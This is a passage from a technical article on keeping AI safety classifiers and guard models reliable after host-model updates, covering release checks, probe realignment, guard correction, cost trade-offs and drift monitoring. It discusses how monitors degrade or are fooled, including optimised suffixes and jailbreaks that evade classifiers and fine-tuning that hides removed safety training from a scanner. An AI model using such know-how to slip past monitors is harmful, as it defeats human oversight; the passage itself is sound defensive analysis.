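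A classifier should not pass merely because its loss of recall is not statistically significant. Suppose that after an update, the classifier misses 10 of 220 harmful prompts that it used to catch and catches 4 that it used to miss. Recall has fallen by 2.7 points. Chance alone would produce a net loss at least this large about 9% of the time, so the loss is not significant at the 5% level. But the upper 95% confidence limit on the loss is 5.5 points, so the operator can't rule out a loss above 5 points. Tsatsos makes the same distinction, describing the transferred probes as similar in observed accuracy but not shown to be equivalent.

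A stricter rule is to release only if that upper limit is below 5 points. If true recall is unchanged and 9% of outcomes still differ, about 220 examples give an 80% chance of passing. A sound classifier would fail the other 20% of the time, and the operator could test more examples before deciding whether to repair it.

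## Repairing or retraining, and what each costs

When a classifier fails its check, the operator can choose among repairs that require anything from a few minutes of computing to thousands of new labels. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining after every update, but this skips the repairs that need less computing and labeling.

| Repair | What it takes | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Stored harmless prompts | Scores that moved but kept their order |
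| Realign the activations | Unlabelled prompts and both versions of the model | Activations that moved by a common rule |
| Refit the probe | Stored labelled prompts | The same, plus some of the old probe's own errors |
| Fine-tune a guard | Labelled texts, a GPU and a full retest | Unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Rebuild the training data | New texts and new labels | Outdated labels or a changed policy |

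The approach that uses the fewest resources is to try the repairs from the top of the table down and stop at the first one that passes the release check. The repairs in the second and third rows apply only to classifiers that take embeddings as input.

### Realignment without labels

Realignment leaves the old probe as it is and translates the updated model's activations back into the old model's coordinates. It works as follows:

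1. Collect unlabelled prompts that resemble live traffic and do not appear in the test set.
2. Run each prompt through the old and the updated model and save both activations, x from the old model and x′ from the new one, at the layer and token position the probe reads.
3. Fit a matrix A and an offset c that bring Ax′ + c as close as possible to x. A common choice is to minimize the sum of ‖Ax′ + c − x‖² over all prompts, plus a penalty on large entries in A.
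4. For each live prompt, compute Ax′ + c and give the result to the old probe, so that s = w · (Ax′ + c) + b.
5. Reset the threshold and repeat the release check.

Duan tested this kind of repair but did not specify the type of map or the number of prompts, so the formula in step 3 is one reasonable version of it.

In the earlier made-up three-coordinate model, a 30-degree rotation involving the prompt's topic lowered the frozen probe's AUC from 0.92 to 0.68. Four pairs of activations would normally determine A and c exactly, and applying the map would return the old probe's AUC to 0.92. Neither a map nor a refit could undo a separate random shift for every prompt.

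Determining an unrestricted map for a real model with 3,584 coordinates would require at least 3,585 pairs. The penalty in step 3 reduces the number required, as does allowing only rotations.

If the operator fits the map by least squares, they can fit 3,584 weights and an offset instead of a matrix with 12.8 million entries. A linear regression that predicts the old probe's scores from the new activations, with the same penalty, gives exactly the score s from step 4. This kind of realignment amounts to training a new probe with the old probe's scores as labels, so it needs no human labels but tends to copy the old probe's mistakes. The full matrix is still useful when several probes read the same layer and position, because the same map works for all of them.

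The threshold needs resetting because regression pulls scores towards their average. Suppose the mapped scores keep the old average but only 90% of the old variance. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that used to flag 1% of them now flags about 0.7%, and the classifier also catches less harm.

The operator also needs the old model, or activations saved from it. Saving one layer's activations for 5,000 prompts, at 3,584 coordinates per prompt and 16-bit precision, takes about 36 megabytes, so it is worth doing before retiring a model.

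### Duan's repair results

Duan tried the least demanding repairs first on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. In 105 of them the probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so Duan never needed to recalibrate scores, train on a few labels or retrain fully.

| Monitor | Cells repaired, of 54 | Original AUC | AUC after realignment |
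|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes | 24 | not given | not given |
| Refusal | 9 | not given | not given |

The count of 111 out of 111 is less impressive than it looks, because Duan considered a repair successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. Taken literally, a harmfulness probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and stayed there would meet the second condition. A refusal probe could probably meet it before any repair, since none in Duan's main experiment fell below 0.70.

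The AUCs in the table are better evidence. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and recovered nearly all of it. These are the "best" results without labels, which suggests that Duan compared several maps. If Duan used the test prompts to choose the best map, the figures are slightly too high.

Duan also ran two controls. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other fitted the map after shuffling the pairs, so each new activation was paired with the old activation of a different prompt. Both made the probes perform much worse than they did without repair. The gains therefore depend on pairing each prompt's new activation with its own old one, not on a general benefit of transforming the activations.

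This is good evidence that realignment works after small fine-tunes of small models. It doesn't show how well a realigned probe performs at a strict threshold, since Duan reports the repairs only in AUC. A map fitted to ordinary traffic could also be inaccurate for rare attacks, which is a good reason to include adversarial prompts in step 1.

### Probes that use angles instead of coordinates

The relative representations that Bakker and Louizos propose, which describe each text by its angles to k fixed anchor texts, avoid the need for a fitted map. If g(x) is the activation vector for text x, and aᵢ is the i-th anchor, the i-th input to the probe is

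rᵢ(x) = arccos[ g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ].

If an update rotated all activations, including those of the anchors, in the same way, the angles would stay the same. The probe always takes k numbers as input, whatever the model's width, so the same probe can run on a model from another developer. The only preparation is to run the anchors through the new model once, which requires no labels.

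The global version joins all the layers, so nobody has to match one model's layers to another's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the joined vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 coordinates. Comparing it with 600 anchors takes about 79 million multiplications per token, roughly 1% of the model's own computation, whereas an ordinary probe takes 4,096 multiplications.

Bakker and Louizos tested whether such probes transfer between six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The safety probes predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would label a model's reply unsafe. For each new model, they chose the probe that worked best on the other models in the pool, so they needed no labels from the new model. They then applied the chosen probes to three models from other families.

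| Model the probe ran on | AUC, BeaverTails | AUC, Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Another model in the pool | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Within the pool, the transferred safety probes kept 85% of the above-chance AUC. Outside it, results ranged from no loss to little better than chance. The BeaverTails figures for the last three models are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of their replies were unsafe, which would be 2 to 10 replies in a test set of 200 prompts. Recall at a 10% false-positive rate fell by more than AUC did, and recall matters more to an operator using a fixed threshold.

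Transfer can also fail when the new model does contain the information. A transferred probe had an AUC of 0.52 when predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve mathematics problems correctly, while probes trained on that model reached 0.79.

An operator could use a transferred probe as a stopgap on the first day with a new host model, while reviewers label the new model's replies. For an update to the same model, refitting an ordinary probe is usually simpler. But the global angle probes degraded less than ordinary probes when the host was fine-tuned, so they may need repair less often.

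### Refitting a probe

Refitting a probe on the stored labelled prompts takes very little computing. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, so running 1,000 prompts of 200 tokens each takes about half a minute on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Fitting the probe takes seconds on a CPU.

Labels are the expensive part of retraining a probe. The operator already has them for a probe that reads prompts, but someone has to label the updated model's replies before the operator can retrain a probe that reads replies.

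A refitted probe can do better than a realigned one because it learns from the labels rather than the old probe's scores. But it can also do worse, because a probe with 3,584 coordinates can easily fit chance patterns in 300 labelled prompts, whereas realignment can use thousands of unlabelled prompts. The two methods share most of their computation, so it makes sense to try both and compare them on labelled prompts that neither has used.

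The same stored prompts can't serve as both training and test data for the same probe. One solution is to divide them into five parts and train five probes, each on a different four parts, then test each probe on the part left out of its training. Together, the five test results estimate how well a probe trained on the whole set will work.

### Correcting a guard without retraining it

A text-level guard has no host activations to realign, but it is usually a language model with activations of its own. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses these activations to correct the guard's verdicts without changing its weights.

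One way to repair a guard is to train two small probes on its internal state, one for texts the guard labels safe and one for texts it labels unsafe. Each probe estimates the probability that the label is wrong under the operator's own written policy. If that probability exceeds one half, the system reverses the label.

The method uses separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. The two probes agreed with the policy more often than a single shared probe did in all 60 paired comparisons.

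Sandoval and Topcu tested the correction on three guards and two datasets, with GPT-5-Nano labelling the texts according to the policy. The correction raised agreement with those labels in all six combinations of guard and dataset, and it caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe texts that the guard had passed, depending on the combination. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, agreement rose from 86.4% to 92.6% and the correction caught 70% of the unsafe texts the guard had missed, but the share of safe texts blocked also rose, from 4.9% to 8.0%.

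The improvement is smaller when measured against human labels. Agreement rose in four combinations but fell in two. The larger fall was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%. WildGuard was trained partly on the same texts, so its starting figure is inflated. Even so, the corrections move a guard towards the judgement of its labeller, GPT-5-Nano, which disagreed with the human labels on 7% to 8% of texts.

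The method avoids retraining the guard, but setting it up takes many labels. Training and calibrating the probes on the smaller dataset took about 9,400 texts. Later repairs need fewer labels. In 100 simulated episodes of changed traffic, updating the probes took a median of 600 labels and at most 1,500, including 300 for testing. Of these episodes, 79 ended with an accepted repair, but in 35 of those 79 the updated probes had no better recall than the old ones.

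This method adds a dependency on the guard. The correction probes read the guard's activations, so they can go stale when someone fine-tunes or replaces the guard, just as host probes do when the host changes. A host update affects them only by changing the replies that the guard processes. Sandoval and Topcu simulated changes in traffic but did not test a host update.

### Fine-tuning a guard can make it worse

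Training a guard takes little computing time. When Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 texts, one run took about six minutes on a single A100 GPU, which comes to about 20 cents at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Labeling and testing cost far more, partly because a fine-tuned guard can be worse than the one it replaces.

Fine-tuning raised the guard's recall by 6.3 percentage points on average, but it also blocked more harmless texts. Four of the five training runs, which differed only in their random seed, exceeded the limit on false alarms. Refitting the correction probes on the fine-tuned guard brought all five runs within both limits, with a recall of 79%, about one point higher than the original guard with refitted probes. Most of the gain from fine-tuning therefore disappeared once false alarms were back within the limits.

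Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, report much worse damage from training on harmless data. They fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 general instruction-following examples and tested them on 20 harmful prompts before and after.

| Guard | Refusals before, of 20 | Refusals after, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 0 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 3 |

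Only the result for Granite Guardian is striking, and even there the measure is questionable. The researchers searched the outputs for words that indicate a refusal, but a guard is meant to output a label such as "unsafe". Before any fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 refused one prompt and gave an ambiguous answer to 18, which reflects the test more than the guard. Granite Guardian's output did change completely, since all 20 answers were ambiguous after fine-tuning, which would break any system that expects a label.

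A second test used published attack prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The attack success rate against WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the fine-tuning. This supports the claim that harmless training data can weaken a guard. But an operator who retrains a guard would normally use safety labels rather than general instructions, so the experiment is more relevant to teams that adapt a guard to a specialist field such as medicine or law.

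As a remedy, Hossain and colleagues add a penalty during fine-tuning for changes in the guard's activations on stored safety prompts, along the directions that separate harmful from harmless inputs. With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, and WildGuard's attack success rate dropped to 3.6%, below its original rate.

The claim that the penalty restores the guard's internal separation is less certain, because the paper gives conflicting figures for what appears to be the same comparison. In the main table, the distance between Granite Guardian's harmful and harmless averages was 12.19 at first and 11.36 with the penalty, a recovery of 93%. The text gives 20.39 and 2.80, which would be a recovery of 14%.

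WildGuard also got worse in the "physical harm" category, which its average does not show. No attacks in that category succeeded against the original guard or the fine-tuned one, but 10% succeeded after training with the penalty. Scores for this category and several others move in steps of 10 points, which suggests that each has ten prompts, so the increase is probably a single prompt. That is too little evidence to reject the method or to approve the retrained guard for release in that category.

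### Rebuilding the training data

A classifier needs new training data when the old labels no longer describe what it should do. This happens after a policy change, and it can also happen when an updated host model writes very different replies or when users' messages involve a kind of harm that the old examples don't cover.

Language models have made labels much cheaper. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial document classifier that passes its least confident cases to a language model and trains on the answers. In a test on news articles, the first classifier was right 66.1% of the time. After retraining with labels for about 330 uncertain articles, it reached 71.8%. The labelling models were right on only 83% to 84% of a separate set of uncertain articles.

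At the prices they report, Claude Opus 5 costs about 0.4 cents per article, or $41 for 10,000 articles. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, would cost 17 cents for all 10,000, but it was right on 80.6% of articles, compared with 92.3% for Claude Opus 5. Chatbot conversations are often longer than the news items in this test and would cost more. Human labels are far more expensive, at $5,000 for 10,000 labels, assuming 50 cents each.

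Labelling only the uncertain cases is risky for a safety classifier, because many of its worst errors may be confident. If an update leaves a probe classifying poison recipes as harmless with a confidence of 0.95, those recipes never reach the labelling model. Sandoval and Topcu found the same limitation when they gave their correction probes only the guard's confidence score. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, the probes caught 22% of the harm that the guard had missed, instead of 70%. An operator should therefore also label a random sample of the texts that the classifier confidently passed.

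### A gate for retrained classifiers

A retrained classifier should pass a fixed test before it replaces the old one. Răduță and colleagues use two checks. First, the new model's F1 must not fall below the current model's on any class the operator has named as critical. Second, the new model must not do worse than the current one on a frozen set of examples that is never used for training. Failing either check blocks the release, even if average accuracy has improved.

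They tested the first check by treating "Business" as the critical class among four news topics. Two models retrained on good labels raised the F1 on Business from 0.61 to 0.69, and the gate let them through. A third model was trained with 60% of the business articles mislabeled. Its F1 on Business fell to 0.35, and the gate blocked it. This shows that the mechanism runs, but almost any test would catch a drop that large. They did not test a loss of two or three points, which is harder to catch.

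A rule that allows no decline at all is too strict, because a new model that is exactly as good as the old one will have a lower measured F1 on a given class about half the time. With five critical classes and independent errors, such a model would pass all five only about 3% of the time. The gate therefore needs a tolerance based on the size of the test set.

Sandoval and Topcu allow recall to fall by up to 5 points and the share of harmless texts that are blocked to rise by up to 5. Their standard gate uses 300 labelled texts, but in the case they fine-tuned, only 47 were unsafe. Recall measured on 47 texts has a standard error of about 6 points, so an unchanged classifier would fail the gate roughly one time in five.

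The small gate also affected the decision to fine-tune. The original guard with refitted correction probes missed the required recall by one text on the gate's 47 unsafe texts, but it passed on a larger set with 573. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the experiment does not show the fine-tune was necessary. Labelling more test examples would have been a better use of money than training a new guard.

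Losses within the tolerance can also add up. In the longer simulations, the score of each accepted repair becomes the standard for the next one. Four repairs that each lose slightly less than 5 points could together lower recall by almost 20 points without failing the gate. Comparing every candidate with the original standard as well as the current model prevents this.

### Check first, or retrain every time?

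Whether it makes sense to retrain after every update depends on the cost of checking a classifier (C), the cost of retraining it (R) and the probability that an update breaks it (p). The operator also checks the retrained classifier, because retraining can do harm.

- Retraining every time costs R + C.
- Checking first costs C, plus another R + C if the classifier fails, which comes to C + p(R + C) on average.

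Checking first is cheaper when C + p(R + C) < R + C, which simplifies to

p < R / (R + C).

Duan's results offer two reference points for p. About 43% of frozen probes had a big drop in AUC after LoRA fine-tuning, and about 2% did after quantization. The costs below are invented. The probe has stored labels, so checking it costs $50 in computing and staff time, and refitting it adds $5. Checking the guard takes 600 new labels at 50 cents each, or $300, and retraining it costs $3,000 in labels and staff time.

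| Classifier and update | Break-even p | Retrain every time | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, p = 0.43 | 9% | $55 | $74 |
| Probe, p = 0.02 | 9% | $55 | $51 |
| Guard, p = 0.43 | 91% | $3,300 | $1,719 |
| Guard, p = 0.02 | 91% | $3,300 | $366 |

For the probe, retraining every time is cheaper after fine-tuning, and checking first is slightly cheaper after quantization. But the formula overstates the cost of a second check, because the operator has already saved the new activations and can test the refitted probe on them for almost nothing. With that correction, checking first would cost $52 after fine-tuning instead of $74. These amounts are so small that cost hardly matters. The operator can refit the probe after every update, test it alongside the old one, and keep the old one unless the new one is clearly better.

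Checking first is much cheaper for the guard at both values of p. The value of 0.43 is probably too high for a guard, because Duan measured it on activation probes. A host update cannot break a guard that reads only prompts, so p is zero in that case. If the guard reads replies, p is above zero, but no study covered here has measured it.

Over a year of weekly updates to the host model, retraining this guard every time would cost about $172,000. Checking it after each update and retraining only when needed would cost about $19,000 if 2% of updates broke it. If the guard reads only prompts, the operator could skip most of these checks and save the money for changes in traffic or policy.

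The formula leaves out the risk that a check misses a failure. If checks miss one failure in five and each missed failure costs L, checking first costs an extra 0.2 × p × L. Retraining the guard every time then becomes cheaper once L exceeds about $18,000 at p = 0.43, or about $730,000 at p = 0.02. An operator who screens for help with biological weapons might well put L above both figures, but would need evidence that the retrained guard is less likely to fail than the old one before choosing to retrain every time.

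The estimate of p should also account for the cheaper repairs. If resetting the threshold fixes most failures, then p for full retraining is only the share that remains. In Duan's repair experiment that share was 0 out of 111, though even if the cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%. This makes little difference for probes, because a labelled refit is so cheap, but for a guard, a threshold reset that works saves the whole $3,000.

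## Monitoring between updates

A release check covers only the updates an operator knows about. Between releases, a provider may change a model without notice, users may start sending different kinds of text, and a classifier may stop returning real scores. Such failures can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review.

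Each kind of failure needs its own measurement.

| What may have happened | What to measure | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A provider changed a model without notice | Outputs, token probabilities or embeddings for fixed prompts | No |
| Users or the host model write different texts | Recent scores and embeddings, compared with a reference | No |
| One kind of harm is growing | Volume and recall for that category | Yes, for recall |
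| The classifier returns no valid score | Share of empty or unreadable outputs | No |
| The classifier misses more harm | Reviewed samples of live traffic | Yes |

Measurements that need no labels use few enough resources to run all day, but they can't show whether the classifier makes more mistakes than before.

### Replaying fixed prompts

To detect an unannounced change, the operator sends the same prompts at regular intervals and compares the results with earlier ones. Since the prompts stay the same, a lasting difference must come from the model or the system that serves it. For an embedding model, the operator can embed 50 stored texts several times on one day to measure how much the vectors normally vary, then raise an alarm if they later move further than that. Replaying labelled prompts through a provider-hosted guard also gives a small test of its accuracy.

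A chat model's replies vary from one request to the next, which makes them harder to compare. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the likeliest tokens. Server load makes these numbers fluctuate, so the team averages them over a batch of requests and computes

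S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ|,

where aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the old and new batches, and n is the number of tokens. To find out how large S gets by chance, they shuffle the requests between the two batches many times and recompute it.

Researchers queried 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

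Sending one request per hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. However, the method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that answered a test request returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method for detecting model changes from the output text alone. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its top token, rounding noise makes the output alternate between the two. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

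The researchers keep five such prompts and sample each one three times per check. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical outputs for any given prompt 25% of the time, but for all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵). Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints changed and did not change back. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one case, in which it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. A customer whose guard screens the replies would have needed to repeat the release check that day.

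Replay can miss a fault that affects only some requests. The same paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and went undetected for weeks. At that rate, a check of 15 requests has a 93% chance of reaching the faulty route at least once, but one or two abnormal outputs may not trigger an alarm. An alarm also doesn't show what changed, since new hardware can have the same effect as new weights.

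Operators who hold the model's weights can inspect its activations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026, listed on Google's research site) presents a scanner that measures how far apart a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts are, and whether the direction between them has changed. The scanner classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly (71%). With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 45% to 88%. It also missed a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the activations looking normal. One "uncensored" model fine-tuned this way had a 97% compliance rate. The scanner checks the host model's safety training, so an operator still has to test the classifier separately.

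### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores

Fixed prompts can't reveal a change in what users send. For that, the operator compares recent scores with a stored reference, often with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test:

1. Store a reference set of scores from a period when the system worked normally.
2. Keep a sliding window of the most recent scores, for instance the last 100.
3. For every value x, compute the share of reference scores at or below x and the share of recent scores at or below x.
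4. Take the largest gap between the two shares. This is the KS statistic, D.
5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the reference is the ten harmless scores from the earlier example: 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.18, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. The ten most recent scores are 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.22, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.92.

| x | Reference scores at or below x | Recent scores at or below x | Gap |
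|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.3 |
| 0.18 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.3 |

The largest gap is at 0.45, so D = 0.5. Two sets of ten scores from the same source differ by at least this much about 17% of the time. With 100 scores in each set, a gap of only 0.2 would be significant at the 5% level.

These textbook probabilities assume a single test. A monitor that repeats the test after every message has many more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts through the whole system, recorded the largest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

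The KS test is poor at detecting changes in rare events. If a share π of the traffic changes and the rest does not, the true gap between the two score distributions cannot exceed π. For example, a tenfold rise in harmful messages, from 1 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000, produces a gap of at most 0.009. The operator would need about 46,000 scores in each set for a gap of that size to be significant.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is more sensitive to small but lasting changes. It adds up how far each score s exceeds its usual average m plus an allowance k:

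C_new = max(0, C_old + s − m − k).

CUSUM keeps a running total that stays near zero when scores are ordinary and grows when they rise persistently, until it triggers an alarm. In a simulation by Leong, the KS test achieved 80% detection only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM achieved the same detection rate when they made up 4%, after about 930 messages. However, two runs on mixed harmless traffic gave CUSUM false-alarm rates of nearly 100% and 6.6%. Leong could not reconcile these results and does not claim that the method is robust.

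### Maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings

Two very different texts can receive the same score, so the traffic can change while the scores stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) looks for changes in the embeddings instead. It starts from a measure of similarity between two embeddings x and y,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets what counts as distant, and a common choice is the median distance between reference texts. The operator then computes three averages:

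MMD² = (average similarity among recent texts) + (average similarity among reference texts) − 2 × (average similarity between a recent and a reference text).

If both groups come from the same source, all three average similarities are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each group and 0.45 between groups, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.30.

To set the threshold, the operator randomly splits the reference embeddings into two groups, computes the MMD² between them, and repeats this, say, 1,000 times. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these values gives a false alarm in about 5% of tests when nothing has changed.

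Leong tried MMD on a subset of the test streams, and it detected all 120 shifts in the first full window. It raised false alarms in 0% to 10% of harmless windows, depending on the classifier, but each classifier had only 30 such windows, so 10% is three alarms.

An unannounced change to the embedding model would also trigger an MMD alert, so the operator should replay the fixed texts before concluding that the traffic has changed.

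### Leong's 800 tests

The main experiment in Leong's paper tested the KS monitor on four classifiers: two small encoder models fine-tuned for moderation (DeBERTa and Text-Moderation), Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from one of five shifted sets:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore
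- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- published jailbreaks
- harmful prompts with suffixes that an algorithm had optimized to fool a classifier

The evaluation consisted of 800 tests, using 20 random seeds and two window sizes. A test succeeded if the monitor raised its alarm after the shift began and raised none on a separate harmless stream. The monitor succeeded in 694 tests (86.8%). The other 106 failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the harmless stream, rather than missed shifts. With a window of 100 scores, the average detection delay was 39.7 prompts.

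| Classifier | Fastest average detection | Slowest average detection | Harmless streams with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 23.5 prompts (jailbreaks) | 36.5 (suffixes) | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 24.8 (jailbreaks) | 34.6 (paraphrases) | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.9 (suffixes) | 93.9 (Singlish) | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 27.6 (jailbreaks) | 85.6 (paraphrases) | 8.0% |

The suffixes were the hardest shift to detect through DeBERTa's scores but the easiest through Llama Guard's, so an operator can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier applies to another.

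These results do not show that the monitor can detect a failing classifier. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so a classifier that worked perfectly would have produced a sharp rise in scores and triggered the alarm. Leong states that the benchmark measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy. The switch was also abrupt and nearly complete, so it was much easier to detect than a new attack in a small share of real traffic. The software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each long text, so in 200 of the 300 examples the classifier received only the harmless part.

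In a smaller test that comes closer to a real failure, Leong took 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa and streamed them through the same system. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because DeBERTa gave these harmful prompts the low scores typical of harmless ones. The set may also have been too small for reliable detection. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's scores, but the monitor on those scores still missed the change in 26 of 40 runs.

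The false-alarm rates also depend on the mix of harmless traffic. Leong set DeBERTa's threshold on prompts from a single dataset and then added ordinary chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold again on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Real traffic could produce more false alarms than these figures show, because Leong had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which excluded 62% of the creative-writing prompts.

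An operator should therefore set the threshold on recent traffic that covers weekdays, weekends and all major groups of users. Leong also recommends updating the reference over time, so that harmless changes stop triggering alarms. However, a slow attack could then become part of the reference. Keeping an older, fixed reference as well guards against this.

Leong also tried using conformal prediction to adjust the classifier after an alarm, without new labels. The method outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. After a shift, it gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the old and new embeddings were so easy to tell apart that every old example received the same minimum weight, and the adjustment had almost no effect. For Llama Guard, compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the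 share of jailbreaks whose label set contained the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5%. The label sets can show which cases to send to a reviewer, but they do not make the classifier more accurate.

### DriftGuard and growth in one kind of harm

A rise in one kind of harm can disappear in overall statistics. DriftGuard, the system that Xin and colleagues propose for toxic comments, therefore compares each new batch with a reference batch in five ways:

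- **Global drift** measures how much the frequencies of short character sequences have changed.
- **Identity-harm drift** measures growth in attacks on people's identity, such as their religion or ethnicity.
- **Uncertainty drift** measures whether more scores lie near 0.5.
- **Toxic-risk drift** measures whether the average score, or the share of comments flagged, has risen.
- **False-negative-risk drift** measures growth in the share of comments that are toxic but that the classifier passes.

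If any measure exceeds its threshold, the system updates the classifier. Xin and colleagues tested this on later comments from Civil Comments and on a switch from the Jigsaw toxic-comment dataset to DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

| Measure | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global drift | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity-attack rate | 0.005 | **0.033** | not available |
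| Uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.007 | **0.219** |
| Average toxic score | 0.03 | −0.001 | **0.141** |
| False-negative risk | 0.005 | **0.012** | **0.131** |

Bold values triggered an update. Global drift stayed below its threshold both times, which supports the case for more specific measures. But on Civil Comments, every measure that triggered an update needed human input, either annotations of identity attacks or the true label of each comment. A live system doesn't have these when comments arrive, so an operator with only the raw comments and scores would have received no alarm. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the false-negative monitor and suggest using delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead, but they did not test these substitutes.

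False alarms also add up, as they do across categories in a release check. DriftGuard has five monitors, two of which check two quantities each, so it checks seven in total. If each check had an independent 5% false-alarm rate, false alarms would trigger an update about 30% of the time.

The update trains a LoRA adapter on 800 recent comments. The target mix is 35% toxic comments with low scores, 25% toxic comments about identity, 25% harmless comments with high scores and 15% uncertain cases.

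| | Recall, Civil Comments | Recall, DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.845 | 0.711 |
| 800 random comments, half toxic | 0.850 | 0.817 |
| 800 targeted comments | 0.878 | 0.852 |

The gain on Civil Comments appears to be real, since the reported recall and accuracy imply that the share of harmless comments flagged stayed at about 21%. On DynaHate, they imply that this share rose from 63% to 71%. Xin and colleagues also set the updated classifier's threshold on DynaHate comments, aiming for a recall of 0.85, while the old classifier kept its Jigsaw threshold, so some of the 14-point gain may come from the new threshold alone. They did not test the simpler alternative of resetting the old classifier's threshold.

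The comparison with random examples is also uncertain. Xin and colleagues report that the random update left fewer missed toxic comments than the targeted one, even though its recall was lower. These results can't both be true on the same test comments. On DynaHate, a recall of 0.817 implies that missed toxic comments made up about 10% of the test set, but the paper gives 7.9%.

The update also needs more than 800 labels, because comments must be labelled before the system can find the toxic ones the classifier missed. The DynaHate pool had 3,000 labelled comments, half for choosing examples and half for setting the threshold. At the 50 cents per label assumed earlier, the pool would cost $1,500 rather than $400.

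### Missing scores that look like real ones

A monitor can receive a score even when the classifier has produced none. Some operators use a reasoning model as the classifier, which writes hidden reasoning before its answer. If the output token limit is too low, the reasoning uses all the tokens and the answer is empty. The software that reads the answer may then fill in a default score.

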